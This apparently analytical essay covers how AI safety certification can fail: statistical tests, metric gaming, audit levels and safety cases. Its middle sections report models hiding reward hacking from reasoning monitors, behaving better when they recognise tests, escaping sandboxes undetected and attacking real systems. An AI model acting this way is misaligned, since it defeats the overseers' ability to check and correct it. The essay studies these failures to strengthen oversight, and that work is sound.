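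Liu and colleagues reduce the number of samples by concentrating on answers that seem likely to become harmful. They estimate that measuring a one-in-100,000 event by ordinary sampling takes about a million answers. Their method starts many answers to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it drops some of the harmless-looking answers and copies the risky-looking ones, adjusting the answers' statistical weights so that the copies don't distort the result.

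For example, suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 1%, and 10 of them look risky. The method might continue with 50 harmless-looking answers that share a weight of 90% and 50 risky-looking ones that share the remaining 10%. Each risky-looking answer now has a weight of 0.2%. If three of them turn out to be harmful and no other answers do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 0.6%.

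The method uses the model's internal activity to predict which partial answers are risky. Liu and colleagues prove that its estimate of the failure rate is correct on average even if these predictions are poor, although it may then be no more precise than ordinary sampling. This makes the method attractive for certification, but each estimate applies to one fixed prompt, and a certifier would have to choose which prompts to study.

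In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) try to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion across many inputs. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if a system must pass through nine levels of danger and has a one in 10 chance of reaching each level from the one before, its chance of reaching the last is one in a billion. The method searches for these steps in the model's internal activity rather than in the text that people might type.

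So far, the method has been tested only on very small models with one, two or four layers, and only for the chance that the model's top choice is one particular word or word fragment. Its estimates can also be wrong if it models normal internal activity inaccurately. Some older methods search for inputs that trigger the event and estimate its probability as zero when they find none, which a certifier could mistake for evidence of safety.

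Parulekar and Liu find that the best method depends on which errors matter most. Their method often did better when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse. A certifier mainly concerned about false passes might therefore prefer the older method, even though it would refuse more safe systems.

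Jones and colleagues' method can work from a model's answers alone, but the certifier then has to sample many answers to each query. A version that needs fewer samples uses the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, and the two newer methods use activity inside the model. Greater access to the model can therefore partly replace additional trials, but it cannot replace knowledge of how people will use the system. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same source as real ones, and warn that this could be false if users adapt their requests to the model.

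### Designing a test and running it

Running a small AI test can be cheap even when the system is very capable. At the median cost of $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000. UK AISI tested the model over four days in November, but Constantin reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. That much specialist time would cost far more than $2,000, and two models solved the resulting test the first time UK AISI tried it on them.

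Other UK AISI tests show how much the running cost depends on the model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a cyber test using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the weights of the last two models. The roughly 70-fold difference between Claude Opus and DeepSeek reflects the price of running the models, not how safe they are.

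A certifier can spread the cost of designing a test over many applicants only by reusing the test. Each reuse gives developers another chance to learn what the test contains, which lowers the cost of passing. A certifier that writes a new test for every applicant avoids this but has to pay for each design.

### How a fixed test loses its deterrent effect

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

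This affects any certificate that relies on an expensive test to deter unsafe developers. Suppose a certificate is worth $100 million, an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing, and the test uses $10 million of computing. An unsafe developer's expected gain from the certificate is $5 million, so it stays away as long as the test costs more than that. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it drops below $5 million in a little over three months. After a year, the test costs about $770,000 and an unsafe developer can expect to profit by more than $4 million from taking it, even though the test and the system are unchanged.

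The true rate could be much higher or lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that range from 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. Even at the lowest rate, the $10 million test would stop deterring unsafe developers in about seven months. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

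These estimates don't directly show what a safety test would cost. They track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, whereas a certifier has to test the model the developer wants to release, which may be new and expensive. Staff time may also not get cheaper nearly as fast. If $6 million of the $10 million paid for staff, the total would never fall below $5 million.

A certifier can also charge a fee unrelated to its own costs. It could keep the price at $10 million as computing gets cheaper and spend the difference on testing small developers. It would then be clear that the fee was deterring unsafe developers, and that safe ones were paying it too.

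Cheaper computing also helps, because the certifier can run more trials for the same money. If the price of a trial falls from $1 to about 8 cents, a $3 million budget buys 39 million trials instead of 3 million. A system that completes them without a failure has an upper bound on its failure rate of one in 13 million. Falling costs should therefore be welcome to a certifier that relies on test results, but should worry one that treats the amount spent on testing as evidence of safety.

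### When imitation gets cheaper

AI can also make it easier to look safe. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies a similar problem in hiring. Job applicants have high or low ability and can pay an AI company to help with their written applications. The employer sees each application but not how the applicant produced it. AI saves low-ability applicants more effort than high-ability ones, so low-ability applicants can more easily imitate a strong application.

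Stronger applicants may still prove their ability, but they might have to spend more to do it. In Spence's example, y units of education cost y for less productive workers and y/2 for more productive workers, and meeting the employer's education requirement raised pay by 1. To deter less productive workers, the employer had to require more than 1 unit, which cost the more productive workers at least 0.5. Suppose AI cuts the two costs to 0.35y and 0.25y. The employer must now require more than about 2.86 units, which costs the more productive workers at least 0.71, even though each unit costs them less than before.

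The outcome can also change from separating to pooling. Weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so they may start paying for it while stronger applicants are still writing by hand. Improving an application slightly can then be less of a burden for a weaker applicant than for a stronger one, so a small improvement doesn't show that an applicant is strong. If a convincing improvement isn't worth making, strong and weak applicants may submit the same application, and the employer can't tell them apart.

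Vaccari finds that evidence AI can't easily help with, such as a supervised work trial, makes this kind of pooling harder to sustain. But more supervision can also leave the employer with less information than before, because the AI company sometimes responds by helping weaker applicants instead of stronger ones.

In AI certification, the written application is like the safety documents and test results a developer prepares itself, and the supervised work trial is like a test the certifier runs on questions the developer has never seen. The comparison is imperfect because Vaccari's applicants can't change their ability, while AI developers can change their systems, and the tools that make an unsafe system look safe could also help repair it. But a developer that only wants the certificate will choose whichever is cheaper, repairing the system or making it look safe.

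## How unsafe systems pass

An unsafe system can pass because its developer deliberately made it look safe, because of luck, or because training changed it in a way nobody intended. The cause matters, since a penalty for cheating only affects developers' decisions. It can't make a test less noisy or stop a model from behaving differently when it detects a test.

### Repeated attempts

If chance affects the result of a test, an unsafe system that fails once may pass the next time. Suppose it passes each attempt with probability q_U and the attempts are independent. Its chance of passing at least once in N attempts is then

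1 − (1 − q_U)^N.

With a false-pass rate of 5%, an unsafe system's chance of passing at least once is 23% after five independent attempts, 51% after 14 and 90% after 45. In the earlier example of a $2 million assessment and a $5 billion release, 14 attempts would cost the developer only $28 million.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some AI companies could test several private variants of a model there and publish only the one with the highest score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models. In a simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way because the stronger family's developer submitted only one model.

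For example, suppose the weaker family's variants average 1,300 points with a standard deviation of 20, and the stronger family's only entry scores 1,320. The best of ten variants from the weaker family will score about 1,331 on average. Some of that gain may be real, since the developer may have picked a better variant. But if luck accounts for half of the variance in the scores, the winner's true score averages about 1,315. Testing the chosen variant again on fresh questions would remove the part of the gain that came from luck.

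A certifier can also require developers to register each attempt before it starts, and publish the failures alongside any certificate. The table shows how much readers can learn from the failures when safe systems pass a test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 5% of the time.

| What outsiders know | Chance if safe | Chance if unsafe | Safe chance ÷ unsafe chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the first attempt | 90% | 5% | 18 |
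| Failed once, then passed | 9% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| Failed twice, then passed | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.2 |
| Passed within three attempts, failures undisclosed | 99.9% | 14.3% | 7 |

If a system fails twice and then passes, its full record is evidence that it is unsafe, even though it holds the same certificate as a system that passed on its first attempt. Outsiders who don't know about the failures would treat that certificate as fairly good evidence of safety. This reading of the record assumes that the system stayed the same between attempts. If the developer found and repaired a fault, the earlier failures should not count against the system, so the certifier also has to know what changed.

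The simplest rule is to limit the number of attempts. With two attempts, a safe system has a 99% chance of passing and an unsafe one just under 10%.

Registration covers only the attempts the certifier sees. A developer can build its own imitation of the test, try 27 variants in private, and register one. The private result won't carry over to the official test if it was only luck, but it will if the chosen variant happens to suit this kind of test. The record will then show a single clean pass.

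An unsafe system can pass by chance, but the developer chooses how many times to attempt certification and which attempts to disclose. A penalty for concealing attempts can therefore deter concealment. It would be hard to justify penalizing a developer for a lucky pass, and the certifier couldn't tell which passes were lucky.

### Optimising for the published measure

Rehearsal is more effective when the developer knows how the certifier calculates the score. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in recommender systems, which social media and video platforms use to choose what each person sees. In the paper's model, a regulator uses an automated detector to score each item from 0 to 1 for how harmful it seems. The platform passes if the average score of the items it shows is at or below a published limit.

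The same harmful post can appear with a different caption, thumbnail or wording. If the detector gives one version a lower score than another, the platform can switch to that version and improve its average score without reducing harm. The main example has three kinds of harmful content, each in two versions.

| Harmful content | Original version's score | Altered version's score | Score after the repair |
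|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Second kind | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Third kind | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

If the limit is 0.20, a platform that shows only the altered version of the first kind passes with an average of 0.15, even though everything it shows is harmful.

The repair, which Burnat and Davidson call the semantic envelope, is to group versions that mean the same thing and give every version the highest score in its group. Harmful items then score at least 0.85. If a share H of what the platform shows is harmful, its average score is at least 0.85H, so passing means that

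H ≤ 0.20/0.85 ≈ 0.235.

The regulator can therefore certify that at most 23.5% of what people see is harmful. Under the original scores, a harmful item can score as little as 0.10, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.20/0.10 = 200%, which is useless because the share can't exceed 100%.

Burnat and Davidson also worked out what a platform would do if it cared only about its own benefit from each item, such as viewing time. Under the original scores, it showed only harmful content. Under the envelope, the harmful share fell to 7.4%, well below the ceiling, because harmless items also have scores above zero and use up most of the allowance. The platform's benefit fell from 0.82 to 0.67 on their scale, so it would prefer the original scores. In 500 randomly generated examples, the harmful share averaged 100% under the original scores and 11.6% under the envelope.

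Giving each version its group's average score would also stop the platform from gaining by switching versions, but the guarantee would be weaker. In the main example, the ceiling would be 42.1%, and the platform would choose a harmful share of 14.6%. Burnat and Davidson prove that the envelope is the most lenient rule that treats all versions in a group alike and never lowers any version's score.

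All of these results come from synthetic tests. For one of them, Burnat and Davidson took real groups of sentences from HateCheck, a public set of cases for testing hate-speech detectors, but invented the detector's scores. A real platform could also exploit gaps in the guarantee, which doesn't cover new versions outside the published groups. If the detector scores every version of some harmful post at 0.05 or lower, the ceiling rises to 4. A platform can also show people mostly the few items that the regulator has wrongly labelled harmless, so a high average accuracy for the labels offers little protection.

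An AI certifier could adapt the idea by grouping requests that ask a chatbot for the same dangerous thing in different words or languages, then scoring each group by the wording that most often gets a harmful answer. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse the published wording 99% of the time, but the model refuses another only 60% of the time. The group's score would be 60%, so the developer would have to improve the model's response to every listed wording. But the developer would have no reason to address unlisted wordings, even though users can choose any wording.

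Scoring by the worst result can also fail safe systems. If a model refuses each of ten wordings 99% of the time and the certifier tries each one 100 times, the model will probably give at least three harmful answers to one of them. The certifier would need to run more trials or set a higher limit on harmful answers to avoid failing the model.

A developer that deliberately tunes its system to the measure is responsible for the result, and a penalty could deter it. But another developer might end up with the same model by pursuing the same score in the sincere belief that a better score meant a safer system. To punish only the first developer, the certifier would have to prove intent.

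### Training that removes the visible symptom

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. One safety measure then improved, as openly discussed reward hacks fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

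Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, terms related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

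If shortcuts also became 26% more common, the number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4% ÷ 11.2% ≈ 4.1). A certifier that counted incriminating words would have seen a large improvement even though the model had become worse.

Developers have a reason to try this kind of training deliberately. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper on reading a model's chain of thought, found that one model could catch another's reward hacking much better by reading its reasoning than by watching only its actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the training reward also produced more capable and better-aligned agents under light optimisation. A developer that saw those early gains might reasonably continue the training.

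The main remedy is to keep some evidence out of training. Google cites the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A certifier could ask developers which signals they trained on, then give those signals less weight. But a developer can't report an accident it hasn't noticed, so the certifier would need to examine the training records itself.

Written reasoning may become weaker evidence even if developers never train on it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by UK AISI, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they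 struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this unasked. Separately, Cheng points out that when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, nobody knew it was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, because the benchmark for this did not exist yet.

A monitor that watches only a system's actions can also miss unsafe behaviour. UK AISI tested this by asking models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated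 actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, UK AISI's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

In Google's case, the hidden shortcuts came from the training process, not from anyone's decision to hide them. Penalties might encourage developers to check their training more carefully, but they might also discourage companies from looking for such accidents or publishing them, which would leave certifiers with less information.

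### Systems that recognise a test

A system can also pass because it behaves better when it suspects that it is being tested, a suspicion researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, a leading model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can suspect a test and still behave the same way, so the 96% doesn't show that the results were misleading. Anthropic has tried to measure whether suspicion affects its models' behavior by examining their internal activity during automated safety audits. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, its tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic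 says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a certifier can't correct the test results.

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). It tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut built in. In one condition, the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The table shows how often each version took the shortcut.

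| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but a large one to the newer model. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and covers one change of wording, which peralice picked because it seemed the most telling.

Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws. A certifier that used only honeypots would have overrated the model.

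Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Claude Mythos 5, the model that attacked real people's systems during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications were invalid, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe the setting is fake. Otherwise evaluators could dismiss any failure in which the model claimed the setting wasn't real.

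Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models did better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models were more aware of being tested. A certifier would reach opposite conclusions depending on which explanation is right.

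By the rule of three, a system that fails once in 1,000 real uses would complete 3,000 representative trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. Suppose that suspecting a test cuts its failure rate by the same proportion as in the Fable 5.2 experiment, from 34 to 7. It would then fail only once in about 4,900 trials and would pass all 3,000 about 54% of the time. Running more trials would give the certifier a more precise estimate of the system's failure rate in tests, but not of its failure rate in real use.

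One remedy is to run the same test with and without signs that it is a test, and treat any difference as a warning. This is practical when failures are common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 34% to 7%, a certifier needs about 30 runs in each condition. Detecting a drop from one in 1,000 to one in 4,900 takes about 15,000 runs in each. The method also works only if the model doesn't recognize the second version as a test, and the certifier may not know which details give it away. Transcripts from real use avoid that problem, but they show failures only after they have happened.

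This kind of false pass comes from the system rather than its developer, unless the developer trained it to behave that way. Fining the developer will not change how a finished model responds to a test. Paying developers when their models behave consistently in paired tests might give them a reason to work on the problem, but they could then train the models to do well on those tests.

### A different system from the one tested

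In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen had sold them in the United States since the 2009 model year, so they had passed the tests for about six years.

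The certifier's test could not have exposed this, no matter how often it was repeated on the same equipment. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote a rule that made its cars behave well only when the software detected a test. Investigators could find the rule in the code and trace the decisions behind it, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. An AI model might learn to behave the same way without anyone having chosen that behaviour, and without containing a rule that people can read.

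An AI developer can cheat more simply by having one version tested and releasing another. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena that it had optimised for conversation, and released a different version for download. Meta's announcement described the entry as experimental, but readers could easily miss this and assume the ranking applied to the released model.

The tested version can also be more dangerous than the one customers use. UK AISI ran the cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the result doesn't describe the product that customers use. A certificate should state which model, instructions, filters and tools the certifier tested.

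To detect whether a developer has changed the model after certification, the certifier can record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and check it against the version in use. This check would miss changes to the filters or instructions around the model. The certifier could also buy access anonymously and repeat some of the tests. If a developer gave 5% of its customers a different version, 60 randomly chosen accounts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that received it. The certifier would still have to use the system's answers to tell the versions apart.

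A developer that knowingly switches versions is responsible for the false pass, so penalties work better here than for any other kind. Because some cheating goes undetected, the penalty must be larger than the gain. If cheating gains a developer G and the certifier catches it with probability d, the penalty must be at least G/d. For a gain of $1 billion and a one in five chance of being caught, that is $5 billion. Better checks reduce the penalty needed, which matters for developers that couldn't pay $5 billion.

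### Why more tests may not help

A certifier might hope to solve these problems by requiring a system to pass several tests. If two tests each have a 10% false-pass rate and their errors are independent, an unsafe system passes both only 1% of the time. But if the same weakness lets it pass both, the second test adds much less. When two tests have the same false-pass rate q and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that an unsafe system passes both is

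q² + ρ·q(1 − q).

At a 10% false-pass rate, this is 1% if ρ is zero, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1.

Test recognition could easily cause such a correlation. Suppose that 5% of unsafe systems recognise every test and behave perfectly in all of them. The other 95% pass each test independently about 5.3% of the time, so each test still has an overall false-pass rate of 10%. The table shows the effect of adding tests, assuming that safe systems fail each one independently 10% of the time.

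| Number of tests | False passes if errors are independent | False passes if 5% recognise every test | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

After the second test, adding more tests of this kind catches almost no more unsafe systems, because nearly all the unsafe systems that still pass would pass any such test. Each added test also makes the certifier refuse more safe systems.

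Correlated errors also weaken deterrence. A certifier that wrongly assumed a 1% false-pass rate from two tests would expect a $10 million entry cost to deter developers of unsafe systems if a certificate was worth up to $1 billion to them. At the true rate of 5.3%, the entry cost deters them only if a certificate is worth up to about $190 million. A developer that knows its unsafe system recognises tests is certain to pass, so it will apply whenever the certificate is worth more than the entry cost.

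The certifier can estimate the correlation between two tests' errors by running both tests on systems it knows are unsafe, such as models deliberately trained to misbehave. If 200 of these systems take two tests with 10% false-pass rates, independent errors would let about two pass both. If 11 pass both, the correlation is about 0.5. However, deliberately flawed models may not have the same weaknesses as the ones developers submit, and the sample may not include models that recognise every test.

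A second test is more useful if its weaknesses differ from the first test's. Two sets of questions from the same certifier, run in the same software and marked by the same automated grader, are likely to share errors. Examining training records might reveal an accident like Google's, which more questions could miss, and buying access anonymously might reveal that the developer sells a different model from the one tested. Neither method would reliably expose a system that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, so the certifier would also need evidence from the model's internals or its real use.

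## How deeply and how often to audit

An auditor who can only prompt a model and read its answers learns what the model does in the situations the auditor thought to try. The auditor needs other kinds of access to find out how the developer trained the model, whether staff follow the company's safety rules, or what the model does inside the company.

| Access | What an auditor could find | What the auditor could still miss |
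|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and safeguards that fail easily | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and behaviour that differs outside tests |
| Model internals | Signs that a model recognises a test or underperforms on purpose | Anything that current methods for reading internals can't interpret |
| Training records | Rewards that encouraged bad behaviour, and bad test results left out of a report | Training runs that the developer didn't record or disclose |
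| Staff interviews | Gaps between written policy and practice | Anything staff don't know or won't say |
| Internal use | Misbehaviour by unreleased models, which may have wider permissions than the public product | Uses that leave no logs |

With "black-box" access, auditors see only a model's outputs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) points out that such access limits how many inputs auditors can try, and that their assumptions shape which ones they choose. Auditors who don't know how the developer built a model may also misjudge why it gave an answer.

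An auditor can also assess one system correctly but misjudge the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A company's main product may be well controlled while a version made for one customer, or a research tool that only staff use, has far weaker safeguards. Or the company might protect its public service but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing hardware and who makes safety decisions.

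### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Two leading developers began giving outsiders this kind of access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, because some relevant information is too sensitive to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which requires several kinds of evidence. Training records may show whether training rewarded such behaviour, tests may provoke it, and logs of internal use may show whether it has already happened. Apollo will also check whether anyone reading the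 models' reasoning would notice it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, another assessor will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

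Apollo's terms with OpenAI restrict what the public will learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo explaining that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This weakens interviews as evidence, because staff are most useful when they reveal what the company's documents leave out. But Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions, so readers can treat a refusal as a warning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

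OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but AI safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will investigate.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits that both end in "no serious problems found" can differ greatly in how thoroughly the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make this difference visible.

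| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can conclude | What they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a model, with filters on or off, plus some documents and interviews | One system has no glaring problems | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, and interviews across the company | The company follows its stated practices in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
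| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | The company has very probably disclosed every major training run and significant safety gap | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or hardware, and collusion |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

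They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include any company that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

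Audits at the recommended levels are better at catching careless developers than dishonest ones. Level 1 auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see, and level 2 auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. A developer that knows its system is unsafe and is willing to lie could pass either, and the price of an audit won't deter it if the release is worth billions.

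However, a level 2 audit could help identify developers that wrongly believe their systems are safe. An entry cost can't screen out these developers. The auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests, look for results it left out, and confirm that the model on sale is the one they examined. A certificate based on such an audit should still state that the auditors assumed the company was honest.

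### Whether an audit can withstand deception

Level 4 was not technically possible when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The embedded assessments of late 2026 provide part of what is needed. Brundage and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside companies as a low-tech way to monitor them, as US regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions. But an auditor with an employee's access can still be deceived in the same ways as an employee.

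The hardest problem for auditors is confirming that they haven't missed anything. Someone could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor who read every document the company provided would see neither. Auditors can partly solve this by accounting for all of the company's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and the auditors can verify 97, any hidden training run used at most 3. Auditors can therefore put an upper limit on the size of a secret project without finding it. This method wouldn't detect weights leaving on a USB stick, so Brundage and colleagues also propose rewards for whistleblowers.

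Auditors also need information that companies and governments have good reason to protect. A zero-knowledge proof might help by letting a company prove a statement about a model, such as that it is the version the auditors tested, without revealing the model. These proofs still take too much computing to be practical at scale. Researchers have tried related methods for confidential testing with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small models that neither organisation used in production. A proof also covers only what someone can state precisely, and nobody can yet write "this model is safe" as a calculation.

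Even a complete and confidential inspection would soon be out of date, so level 4 also needs equipment that reports changes as they happen. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to test this equipment by attacking it before anyone relies on it. They also warn that auditors will eventually have to plan for AI systems that themselves try to deceive them. In January 2026, they thought systems capable of very sophisticated plots against an audit were at least a few months away.

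### The security risks of access

Each additional person who can read a model's weights increases the risk that they will be stolen or lost. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues studied these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. After interviews and three workshops, involving 39 experts in all, they sorted the risks into seven categories: theft of a model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. They then rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. The table lists some of the risks they rated high, with mitigations they suggest.

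| Access | Risks rated high | Possible mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Bypassing safeguards | Time-limited testing and agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Reading internals | Theft and accidental exposure | Secure computing environments that block exports |
| Changing internals | Tampering, bypassing safeguards and lingering access | Isolated environments for modifying the model, and logins that expire automatically |
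| Training data | Reconstruction of methods and accidental exposure | Access only to what the task requires |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins and lingering access | Hardware security keys and regular checks of who still has access |

Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, but it helps auditors because slight retraining can bring out abilities that the model doesn't show when asked. Auditors could make such changes to an isolated copy and delete it afterwards, so that the changes don't reach the model customers use.

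These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They cover only access by private evaluators and researchers, not government regulators, to models whose weights the developer hasn't released. A developer might cite security to avoid scrutiny, but the table makes this harder because most of the risks can be addressed without refusing access. When a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst about what they couldn't see, as financial auditors may do.

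### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In an ordinary test, a system passes unless the auditor finds a fault. With a safety case, the developer has to explain why the system is safe, and the certifier can refuse a certificate because the explanation has a gap, even if nobody has seen the system fail.

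Suppose a developer argues that its model can't sabotage the company's research because a monitor would catch it. The auditor can ask how often the monitor missed sabotage that testers had planted. If the developer never ran such a test, the argument fails. The auditor can also see how much the argument depends on each step. If a case needs four claims to be true and the auditor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%.

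The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and healthcare later adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts this history and criticizes how AI researchers have used safety cases so far. In established industries, engineers start the safety case at the design stage and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout development, not just because test flights don't crash. Many AI safety cases are instead justifications prepared just before release. In one published example, the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on test evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

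The aircraft comparison is limited because the developer of a learned system can't trace behaviour back to design decisions as an aircraft engineer often can. But training decisions still matter. In a running safety case, developers would have to record and defend decisions such as Anthropic's choice to leave out the tasks that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting failure.

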